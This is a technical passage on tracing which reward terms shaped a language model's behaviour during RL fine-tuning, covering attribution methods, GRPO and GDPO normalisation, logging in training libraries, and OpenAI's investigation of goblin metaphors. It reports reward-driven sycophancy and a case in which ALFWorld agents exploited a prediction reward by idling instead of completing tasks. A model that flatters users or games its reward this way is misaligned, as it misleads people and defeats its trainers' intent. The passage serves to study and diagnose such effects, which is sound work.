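Sampling from the reference policy can help. Each response then gets the weight exp(R₋ᵢ/β), where R₋ᵢ is the total reward without term i. In the example with β = 0.1, a typical set of 1,000 reference samples contains 500 of A, 300 of B and 200 of C. The weight of C is negligible, so the estimate is 300/800 = 0.375, the correct value. The difficulty still arises on hard tasks, where the reference policy seldom produces a response that scores well. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate β log Z(x) from eight reference samples per mathematics problem. They show that the estimate's bias shrinks quickly with more samples if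 the reference policy's chance of a correct solution isn't too close to zero.

Third, the method fails when the trained policy isn't at its optimum. Suppose early stopping has halved every log-ratio in the example, so that the share of flattering responses is 0.581. Reweighting at full strength to remove approval gives a share of 0.338, but a run without approval that stopped equally early would have reached 0.457. The method therefore makes approval's effect look about twice as large as it was. Brantley and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with four algorithms. All four versions solved 57–58% of the problems in one test set, but their divergence from the reference policy ranged from 0.069 to 0.151, so at most one of them can be the optimum for any given objective.

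An actual ablation doesn't depend on this assumption. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), for example, describes retraining a model with each of five reward terms set to zero in turn.

### Four ways to share the rise in flattery

The two terms together raised flattery by 0.170. Each row below gives one way of dividing that rise.

| Method | Approval | Correctness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one term from the full reward | +0.242 | −0.061 | 0.181 |
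| Adding one term to no reward | +0.231 | −0.072 | 0.159 |
| Shapley average | +0.237 | −0.067 | 0.170 |
| Growing both weights together | +0.241 | −0.071 | 0.170 |

Removing a term shows what would change if the developers dropped it and kept the rest. Without the approval term, flattery would fall from 0.670 to 0.428. That is more than it rose in training, because the correctness term would then lower it below its starting level. Adding a term to a reward with no other terms shows what that term would have done alone.

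Neither pair sums to 0.170, because the terms interact. The two separate effects sum to 0.159, and the remaining 0.011 arises only when both terms are present. Adding each term alone leaves out this interaction, and removing each alone counts it twice. The effects do sum to 0.170 if the investigator adds the terms in a fixed order. Adding approval first gives +0.231 for approval and −0.061 for correctness, while adding correctness first gives +0.242 for approval and −0.072 for correctness.

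The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is the average over all orders. With n terms, it gives term i the share

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

where S runs over every set of terms that lacks i, and F(S) is the frequency of the behaviour at the optimum for the terms in S. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use it to divide a reward among parts of a text, and Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, to divide one among cooperating agents. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares add up when two games are combined. Shares can be negative, as they are for correctness here. The calculation needs F for all 2ⁿ sets of terms, or 512 for a reward with nine.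 Training that many models is hopeless, but reweighting can estimate every F from one set of scored samples if the samples cover enough of the possible responses.

The last method starts from the reference policy and increases both weights in proportion until they reach their full values. At each step, a term's contribution is its covariance with flattery times the increase in its weight, divided by β. The term's share is the sum of these contributions.

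| Fraction of full weights | Covariance with approval | Covariance with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | −0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.243 | −0.070 |
| 1 | 0.221 | −0.044 |

The average over the whole path is 0.241 for approval and −0.071 for correctness. These shares must sum to 0.170, the total change in flattery, because the contributions at each step account for all of that step's change. This method measures how much each term contributed as all the weights increased in fixed proportion. Increasing the weights this way has the same effect as lowering β, so the path doesn't show the course of the training run, in which the model may have learned one criterion long before the other.

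The path method has the advantage over the Shapley value of not depending on how the designers divided the reward into terms. If they had entered approval as two identical terms of weight 0.5, the policy would be the same, but the Shapley share of correctness would change from −0.067 to −0.068. The path shares of the other terms would stay the same, and approval's 0.241 would be split equally between its two halves.

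In this example all four methods give similar results: approval increased flattery and correctness reduced it slightly. But the methods can also disagree widely. Suppose two graders both reward flattery, and each adds 3 to its log-odds. The probability of flattery is 0.500 with neither grader, 0.953 with either one alone and 0.998 with both. Removing one grader from the pair lowers the probability by only 0.045, so each seems to have little effect. Adding one grader to no reward raises it by 0.453, so each seems responsible for nearly all of the increase. The Shapley and path methods both assign 0.249 to each grader. That is a reasonable way to divide the increase, but dropping one grader would still lower the probability by only 0.045.

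### The reference policy's share

All these methods divide among the reward terms only the 0.170 rise in flattery, from 0.500 before any reward was applied to 0.670 at the end. Someone who asks which term caused a particular flattering response may therefore be asking about a habit the model mostly had already.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). The base models, trained only to predict text, already scored between 41% and 78%. After supervised fine-tuning, scores were at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the benchmarks asks the model to choose between two opinions, so random answers would score about 50%,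 and some of the base models' measured sycophancy may be due to chance. On the same benchmark, OLMo 3's score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% when its developers followed preference training with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards.

How much of a behaviour comes from the reference policy also depends on which behaviour is measured. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model was already swayed by a claim placed in the question, and more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when the user then objected without giving a reason or another answer, while every later checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. The base model of Tülu 3 was also tested in the first study, where it gave up 59% of its correct answers under pushback, but the objections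 in that study escalated to arguments and citations.

A term's effect also depends on the reference policy. The factor F(1 − F) in the covariance is largest when half the responses show the behaviour and approaches zero when almost none or almost all do. In the example, approval alone raises the share of flattering responses by 0.231, from 50% to 73%. If only 2% of the reference policy's responses had been flattering, the same term with the same weight would have raised the share to about 5%.

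## How the optimiser changes the weight of each term

The calculations so far have used the designers' weights unchanged. This is correct for the exact optimum of the objective, but GRPO and similar algorithms process the scores before using them to update the model. As a result, one point on the same term can count ten times as much on one prompt as on another, and for some groups of rollouts the nominal weight makes no difference.

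### From scores to an update

To get a rollout's advantage on a prompt x, GRPO adds up its weighted scores, subtracts the group's average total and divides by σ(x), the standard deviation of the totals in the group. Since the total is a weighted sum, the advantage of rollout j also splits into terms:

Aⱼ = Σ (wᵢ/σ(x)) × (rollout j's score on term i − the group's average score on term i)

One point on term i is therefore worth wᵢ/σ(x). All terms in a group share a divisor, so their relative weights stay as the designers set them. But σ(x) differs between prompts and changes during training.

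Subtracting the average is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it amounts to comparing each rollout with the average of the others, which leaves the objective unchanged. Dividing by σ(x) does change the objective. Suppose correctness has weight 1 and format has weight 0.1, and the model writes four rollouts for each of two prompts:

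| Prompt | Correctness | Format | Totals | σ(x) | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.502 | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
| Hard | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.050 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

Good format adds 0.2 to the advantage on the moderate prompt and 2 on the hard one. It would also add 2 on a prompt where all four answers were correct, so the format term gains influence on problems the model has mastered as well as on those it can't solve. From the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all right or all wrong. The model learns nothing from these groups when correctness is the only term, but if a second term varies within them, it alone determines their advantages.

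*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an automatic adjustment of the step size to each prompt. But the division also magnifies small differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. If one list in a group includes an item that one person in 40 named, and the other lists include no named items, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this reward diverged, although another model trained normally once the developers also controlled list length.

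GRPO can use the same rollouts for several updates, and clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction of the advantage. Clipping uses the total advantage, not each term's share, so a term can lose its influence on a token because of what the other terms contributed.

The division also affects the methods in the earlier sections. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty after normalising, so σ(x) rescales the reward but not the penalty. With very large groups and no clipping, training can settle only where each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/(βσ(x))), with σ(x) measured under the final policy. In the three-response example, GRPO with β = 2 settles at σ(x) = 0.499, so βσ(x) is almost exactly 1 and the policy is nearly identical to the one the original objective produced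 with β = 1. An investigator who found β = 2 in the configuration and ran the regression would report weights of about 2 for correctness and approval, when both were 1. With β = 1, GRPO would not settle on a mixture. As response B became more common, σ(x) would shrink and the effective weights would grow, until the model gave only B.

### Terms whose scores vary more

The effective weight gives the value of one point, but a term's influence also depends on how many points separate the rollouts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the correlation between a term and the advantage is

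(σᵢ² + the sum of term i's covariances with the other terms) / (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the term, with its weight included, and σ is that of the total. For uncorrelated terms this is σᵢ/σ. If two such terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26 = 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second term almost completely determines the advantage, even if the designers gave both terms a weight of 1.

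Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more. With a Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simplified English instead of Japanese. Leaving out the division by σ(x) reduced the problem but did not remove it. Readability still rose to 0.77 and accuracy fell to 0.63. The formula would suggest this result, because dividing both terms by the same number doesn't change which of them varies more.

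Differences in scale can also come from a grader. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge responses against a list of criteria. The gap between a judge's average scores for responses that meet a criterion and those that don't may be large for one criterion and small for another. A criterion's effective coefficient is its weight times this gap. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every gap to the same size, the share of groups that the total score ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. Unequal effective coefficients are therefore not necessarily a mistake.

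### Normalising each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that normalising the sum also discards information. For example, suppose two rollouts are each scored by two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707 (dividing by the number of rollouts minus one, as is common). The advantages are −0.5/0.707 = −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are the same.

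| Totals | Sum, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise, then sum (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The nominal weights then matter only if changing them changes which rollout has the higher reward. If both rollouts are wrong and only one has the right format, any positive format weight gives the correctly formatted rollout an advantage of 0.707 and the other −0.707.

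GDPO normalises each term within the group, multiplies the results by the nominal weights and adds them. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before that last step, one point on term i adds wᵢ/σᵢ(x) to the sum, where σᵢ(x) is the standard deviation of that term's raw scores in the group. The terms' relative weights therefore also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and 15 of 16 have the right format, and both terms have weight 1. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.242, so a correct answer adds 2 points of advantage and the right format adds 4.1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, criticise this weighting because a term that the model has nearly mastered keeps a substantial influence. Their alternative reduces a term's weight as its average score approaches the maximum.

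In tests by Liu and colleagues, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable. The difference in scale between the rewards may also have contributed, since correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1.

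In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in mathematics when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with equal weights on accuracy and length. Summing before normalising gave an average accuracy of 39.0%, while GDPO gave 13.4%, below the model's 25.8% before training. Normalising the terms separately without GDPO's final rescaling gave 38.8%, so the rescaling, or the way they implemented it, seems to have caused the failure. A step that treats all the terms alike can evidently still change which of them the model learns.

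### Easy terms

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, and its correctness score fell during that time. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps.

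Liu and colleagues then tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight of the length reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of overlong responses changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward regardless of the weights, although their result at 0.25 shows that a large enough reduction matters. For GRPO, the cancellation described above may be part of the explanation. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, length alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight.

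Other experiments show that the effect of a weight is hard to predict. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) raised the weight of one of three rewards for an image generator from 1 to 4, 7 and 10. As expected, the score on that reward rose and the other two fell. But in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward that gave syntax 60% of the weight produced a syntax score of only 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. A term's nominal weight is therefore weak evidence of whether it shaped the model.

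### A coefficient that cancels

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a case where a tiny term ruined the training. The agents were Qwen3 models carrying out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They received 10 points for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. With Φ as the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1, each step earned

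λ × (Φ at this step − Φ at the previous step)

The coefficient λ was 0.1. The intermediate values cancel over a whole task, so the prediction reward can total at most 0.1. That is 1% of the reward for success, so the term looks harmless judging by its size alone.

Now consider a group in which every rollout fails. Let C be the task reward they all receive, s a rollout's total prediction reward before multiplying by λ, and p its penalty for invalid actions. Its reward is R = C + λs − p, and its advantage is

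A = (λ(s − average s) − (p − average p)) / (standard deviation of (λs − p) + ε)

where ε = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. C has dropped out. If λ times the standard deviation of s is much larger than both ε and the standard deviation of p, this becomes

A ≈ (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s)

If the penalties don't vary, λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for s, λ would have to fall to 0.000005 before ε halved the advantage. If the penalties vary much more than λs, the advantage is approximately −(p − average p) divided by the standard deviation of p, which doesn't contain λ. The value of λ therefore matters only when λs and p vary by similar amounts.

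Wang's software normalised the rewards of individual steps instead of whole rollouts, pooling up to 200 steps from four rollouts. The rewards for single steps could keep fluctuating, so the limit of 0.1 on the total gave no protection. The larger pool also allows larger advantages, because a value can be at most 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in a pool of four, but about 14 in a pool of 200.

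Wang trained 4-billion-parameter agents with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages in failed groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend across the tenfold range. All three runs collapsed, ending with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, compared with 49.5% for a run without the prediction reward. The collapsed agents had learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. They predicted their observations perfectly but used up all 50 steps without completing a task.

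When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward by itself had almost no effect. Keeping the division but dropping the groups in which every rollout failed also prevented the collapse, with a success rate of 39.6%. Normalising the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does, and capping its contribution gave a success rate of 31.2%.

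Runs with the same invalid-action penalty and normalisation but no prediction reward never collapsed. This is stronger evidence that the prediction reward was responsible than the unchanged advantages, which the penalty could also have produced. A random reward with the same variance reduced success to 23.4% without causing the collapse, which suggests that the collapse also required a reward the agent could exploit. Most of these variants had only one run, and all used Qwen3 models. But success rates among healthy 4-billion-parameter agents differed by only 4 to 17 percentage points between repeated runs, far less than the gap between collapsed and rescued runs.

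In another run, Wang gradually lowered λ to zero. Performance began to collapse when λ was still about 0.068, and it didn't recover during the last 30 or so steps, when the prediction reward had practically disappeared. An investigator who looked only at the final weights would have ruled out the prediction reward, even though it caused the failure.

### Rewards that depend on another score

Some designers prevent an easy term from dominating by granting it only if a harder one passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues changed their length reward so that a short response received the point only if it was also correct. On AIME, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, lowering the weight of the length reward steadily increased that share, as intended.

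*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition for image captions. It rewards linguistic quality only if a caption's length, relative to a reference caption, is within a set range. Length affects the reward only through this condition. A recorded language score of zero could therefore mean poor writing or the wrong length, unless the developers also log the score before applying the condition.

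With a condition, the reward is no longer a weighted sum of separate scores. If c is 1 for a correct response and a is 1 for a flattering one, paying for approval only when the response is correct gives

R = c + c × a

A response that is both correct and flattering earns one point for being correct and a second for being both. The formula is consistent with crediting the second point to approval, to correctness or equally to each, so the reward has no unique additive split between the terms.

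Removing a term becomes ambiguous as well. Suppose the designers want to know how the correctness term affects flattery in the three-response example. They could delete the separate point for correctness and keep the condition on approval, or delete both:

| Reward | A: blunt, correct | B: flattering, correct | C: flattering, wrong | Trained probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + c × a | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.640 |
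| c × a (condition kept) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.670 |
| a (condition deleted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

At the exact optimum with β = 1, flattery rises by 0.030 with the condition kept and by 0.091 with it deleted. Both runs could be described as training without the correctness term, but the estimated effect is about three times as large when the condition is deleted.

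## Recording each term's score during training

A term's effective weight depends on how the other rollouts in the group scored, so an investigator can't work it out afterwards from the configuration file without the individual scores. Training software computes these scores, but by default it often saves little more than averages.

### A usable record

The table shows the main part of a usable record for one prompt. A model wrote four rollouts, of which 2 and 3 flatter the user. Three terms (correctness, approval and format), each with weight 1, scored them. The total scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.447. Under GRPO, a term's contribution to a rollout's advantage is the term's score minus the group's average score for that term, multiplied by the term's weight and divided by 0.447.

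| Rollout | Correctness | Approval | Format | R | From correctness | From approval | From format | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.12 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 (flattering) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 3 (flattering) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −1.12 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | −1.12 | −0.22 | 0 | −1.34 |

With the raw scores, an investigator can recalculate the totals under other weights. The contributions show what the optimiser used after normalisation. If a term counts towards the reward only under some condition, such as a length limit, the record should also include its score before that condition was applied.

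Each row needs the rollout's prompt and group, because advantages compare rollouts within a group. It also needs the KL penalty, which isn't a reward term but still moves the policy. It needs the full text of the response, because usually nobody was scoring the behaviour under investigation at the time. The row should name the checkpoint that generated the rollout, so that the investigator can later sample more responses from the same policy. It should also distinguish a score of zero from a term that didn't apply to the prompt.

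Storing all this takes little disk space. A run of 500 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step produces 512,000 rollouts. At about 1,000 tokens or 4 kilobytes each, their text takes up 2 gigabytes, while a single checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

### What training libraries save

TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function every ten steps and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Another library, swift, also logs a mean and standard deviation for each function. TRL saves rollouts only if the user turns on a setting called log_completions. The code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* then writes a file at each logging step with the prompts, the responses, every reward function's score and the advantage. The advantage is a single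 number per rollout, but an investigator who knows the weights can split it by term, as in the table above, if the file contains the whole group. The file has no column for the KL penalty.

TRL logs the average KL divergence only if β is above zero, and β defaults to zero. A run with β at zero has no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply to it, and neither do the regression and reweighting methods that rely on the formula. The scores recorded for each term during training are therefore even more valuable for such a run.

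Another common library, verl, records less by default. The metrics in its guide to settings and logs, *训练配置参数与指标说明* (2026), include the mean, maximum and minimum of the total score, the reward and the advantage. Figures for individual terms appear only if the user chooses GDPO, which normalises each term separately. By default, verl has no location set for storing rollouts and saves no checkpoints. Its *Config Explanation* also lists zero as the default number of validation responses to log. With only these records, a researcher cannot split the total score by term after the run.

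OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes a custom reward function that returns the rewards for calculating advantages and a dictionary of extra values for the dashboard. If the function adds up several terms, the developer has to put each term's score in the dictionary, because otherwise the library receives only the sum.

Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, which covers the company's Tinker training service, describes the fullest of these records. The software writes one line per rollout, with the total reward, the group and any metrics the task reports, such as whether the answer was correct. It also saves the configuration and the developer's latest code changes, which help show which scoring rules were used. However, by default it saves the full text and the reward breakdown for only four groups per iteration.

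### What average curves hide

Even a separate curve for each term is a poor guide to which term changed the model's behaviour, because a term's average score can rise when another term rewards the same responses. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are correct, and 80% of the correct responses but only 20% of the wrong ones are long. Training on correctness alone, with weight 1 and β = 1, raises the share of correct responses from 50% to 73% and the share of long responses from 50% to 64%. If the developers had added a tiny reward for length, its curve would have risen in the same way, and they might have credited the length reward with a change almost entirely due to the correctness reward.

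A term's curve can also stay flat even though the term affects the model's behaviour. In the three-response example from the first section, suppose correctness has a weight of 0.5 and approval a weight of 1. At the optimum, 80% of responses are correct, the same as under the reference policy, but without the correctness term the share would have fallen to 71%.

A saturated term, one on which nearly every rollout gets the same high score, can look important long after it has stopped affecting the model's updates. In the table above, format supplies half of the average reward, more than either of the other terms, but contributes nothing to any advantage. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay calls absolute reward values meaningless under GRPO because the algorithm normalises them within each group. This is true for the update, but the values still show how well the model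 does on each criterion.

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), a guide to monitoring the training of diffusion models, suggests watching the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A share that stays above about 0.5 indicates saturation or badly chosen difficulty. The average spread within groups tends to shrink earlier and can serve as a warning. TRL logs a similar share by default, but for the total reward only. A group in which every answer is wrong and only the format varies therefore counts as informative, even though correctness has dropped out of the comparison. To catch this, developers would need to log the share for each term.

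Batch statistics also mix differences between prompts with differences among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a batch has two prompts with four responses each. In one case, every response to the first prompt gets 0.9 for approval and every response to the second gets 0.1. In another, each prompt has two responses at 0.9 and two at 0.1. Both cases have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, but approval has no influence on the update in the first case, whereas in the second it distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. Wang's study of the prediction reward has this limitation because its logs contain only batch means.

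### Shares of the variance

A better summary of a term's influence on a group is its share of the variance of the total reward:

share of term i = Cov(wᵢrᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The investigator calculates both quantities within the group. The shares sum to 1 because R is the sum of the weighted terms, so their covariances with R add up to the covariance of R with itself, which is Var(R). Under GRPO, the share also equals the group average of the term's contribution multiplied by the total advantage, so it measures how far the term pulled in the direction the update took. A negative share means the term mostly pulled the other way.

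On the moderate prompt from the previous section, where correctness had weight 1 and format had weight 0.1, correctness has a share of 0.99 and format has a share of 0.01. On the hard prompt, where every answer was wrong, format has a share of 1. GRPO gives the advantages in both groups the same variance, so it makes sense to average the shares across groups, leaving out any group whose totals are all equal. Format's average share over the two prompts is 0.505, although its nominal weight is only a tenth of correctness's.

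A term with a share of zero can still affect training. In the table above, the variance of R is 0.2, and so is the covariance of correctness with R. Correctness therefore has a share of 1, and approval and format have shares of 0. Format had no effect on the advantages, but approval is the only reason that rollout 2 has a higher advantage than rollout 1. Without approval, the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1. Approval's share is zero because the correct rollouts happened to have lower approval scores, so its covariance with correctness, −0.05, cancels its own variance of 0.05.

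### Comparing rollouts of the same task

To find out which term encouraged a particular behaviour, the investigator can compare the rollouts for a prompt that show it with those that don't. For each term this gives a difference:

Dᵢ(x) = (average rᵢ with the behaviour) − (average rᵢ without it)

The flattering rollouts in the table average 0.7 on approval and the other two average 0.3, a difference of 0.4. For correctness and format, the difference is 0. Multiplying each term's difference by wᵢ/σ(x) converts it into advantage. Approval gave the flattering rollouts 0.89 more advantage than the others, and it was the only term that favoured flattery in this group, even though its share of the variance was zero.

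As with the covariance formula, in which this difference is one of the factors, the comparison has to stay within a prompt.

Rare behaviours require a lot of data. If 1% of rollouts show a behaviour, only about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one such rollout. Tinker's default of four groups with full text per iteration would give 2,000 groups over 500 iterations, of which about 155 would be usable.

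A consistent difference still doesn't prove that the grader responded to the behaviour itself. Answers with a whimsical metaphor may also be livelier in general, and a reward for liveliness would favour them even if the metaphor didn't affect the score. The investigator can check this by replacing only the metaphor and scoring the answer again. The distinction matters less for causal attribution, since the update makes the metaphor more likely in either case.

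### The goblin investigation

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind to trace the goblin metaphors described in the first section. The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often, which did not seem alarming at that stage. The timing of the increase was not enough to attribute it to any one reward, because a new model differs from its predecessor in too many ways.

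A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis. The playful "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it. This measurement shows only where the mentions occurred, although The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) reports that Nerdy "drove" them. According to OpenAI, the quirk was partly due to the personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. People who choose such a personality may also ask about different subjects. Still, the concentration of mentions gave the investigators a good reason to examine how OpenAI had trained the personality.

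They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement-learning outputs with and without the creature words on the same task. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets mentioned in the first section. This is much stronger evidence than the figures from ChatGPT's traffic, since differences between tasks can't explain it.

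The percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. An outsider would need that difference and the reward's weight to calculate how strongly the reward pushed the model towards creature words. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the reward that stood out belonged to the personality in which most of the goblins appeared. But the percentage alone can't rule chance out, because OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets or rewards it examined. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, a reward with no preference would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. Among 20 such rewards, at least one would do so about a quarter of the time. With 210 datasets and the same percentage, the probability would be negligible.

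The goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy prompt still needed explaining, since the reward never applied there. OpenAI attributed them to transfer because mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

For a rare word, equal relative growth means nearly equal growth in log-odds. An increase from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, and one from 0.03% to 0.06% adds 0.69. A single change in the network that favoured creature words everywhere would produce this pattern, as OpenAI's explanation suggests. A different reward or a change in the training data could also produce it by favouring those words under every prompt. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the other rewards' scores in rollouts without the Nerdy prompt, which might have narrowed down the cause. If none of those rewards gave higher scores to creature words in these rollouts, direct reinforcement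 by another reward would be an unlikely cause.

OpenAI also described how the habit could have grown through supervised fine-tuning. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention creatures. Creatures then become more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts later become fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

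The search showed that the words were in the data. The claim that they came from earlier rollouts and strengthened the habit is an inference, because OpenAI didn't publish how many of the examples the model had written, how this compared with ordinary text, or what happened when it trained without them. If the inference is right, a reward term can affect a later model even when none of the rewards in that model's own training depend on mentions of goblins, and the scores from the later run would not reveal the cause.

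OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often afterwards. This intervention changed which prompt users could select but didn't change the trained model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even outside Nerdy. Its training had started before the investigators found the cause. The increase is consistent with both transfer and reuse of the model's outputs, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

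For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt that, as The Decoder quotes it, bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Because the instruction suppresses these mentions, later counts from Codex can't be used to measure how strong the underlying habit is. OpenAI has not published a pair of training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, which would help isolate that reward's effect.

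### Prompts where the term never applied

The formula for the optimal policy cannot represent this kind of transfer because it treats each prompt separately. Without the Nerdy prompt, the Nerdy term adds nothing to any response's reward, so it multiplies every probability by exp(0) = 1 and leaves the optimum unchanged. The reweighting method also treats each prompt separately, so on ordinary prompts it would estimate that removing the Nerdy reward has no effect on the number of goblins.

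A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. In a minimal model, the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are b on an ordinary prompt and b + c with the Nerdy prompt. Training on Nerdy rollouts raises b + c. Since b and c contribute equally to this sum, gradient ascent raises each by the same amount, so half of the increase in log-odds also applies to ordinary prompts. If the rate with the Nerdy prompt goes from 2% to 4%, the rate on ordinary prompts goes from 0.030% to 0.043%, although no term rewarded mentioning a goblin on those prompts.

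That is a rise of 43%, compared with 100% under the Nerdy prompt, whereas OpenAI found that the two rates rose by nearly equal proportions. In this simple model, equal proportions would mean that training changed almost nothing except b, or that something else, such as the fine-tuning data, also raised the rate on ordinary prompts. A large network has far more ways to share what it learns across prompts, so we can't tell from this calculation which explanation is right. The calculation does show that we should expect some transfer unless training prevents it.

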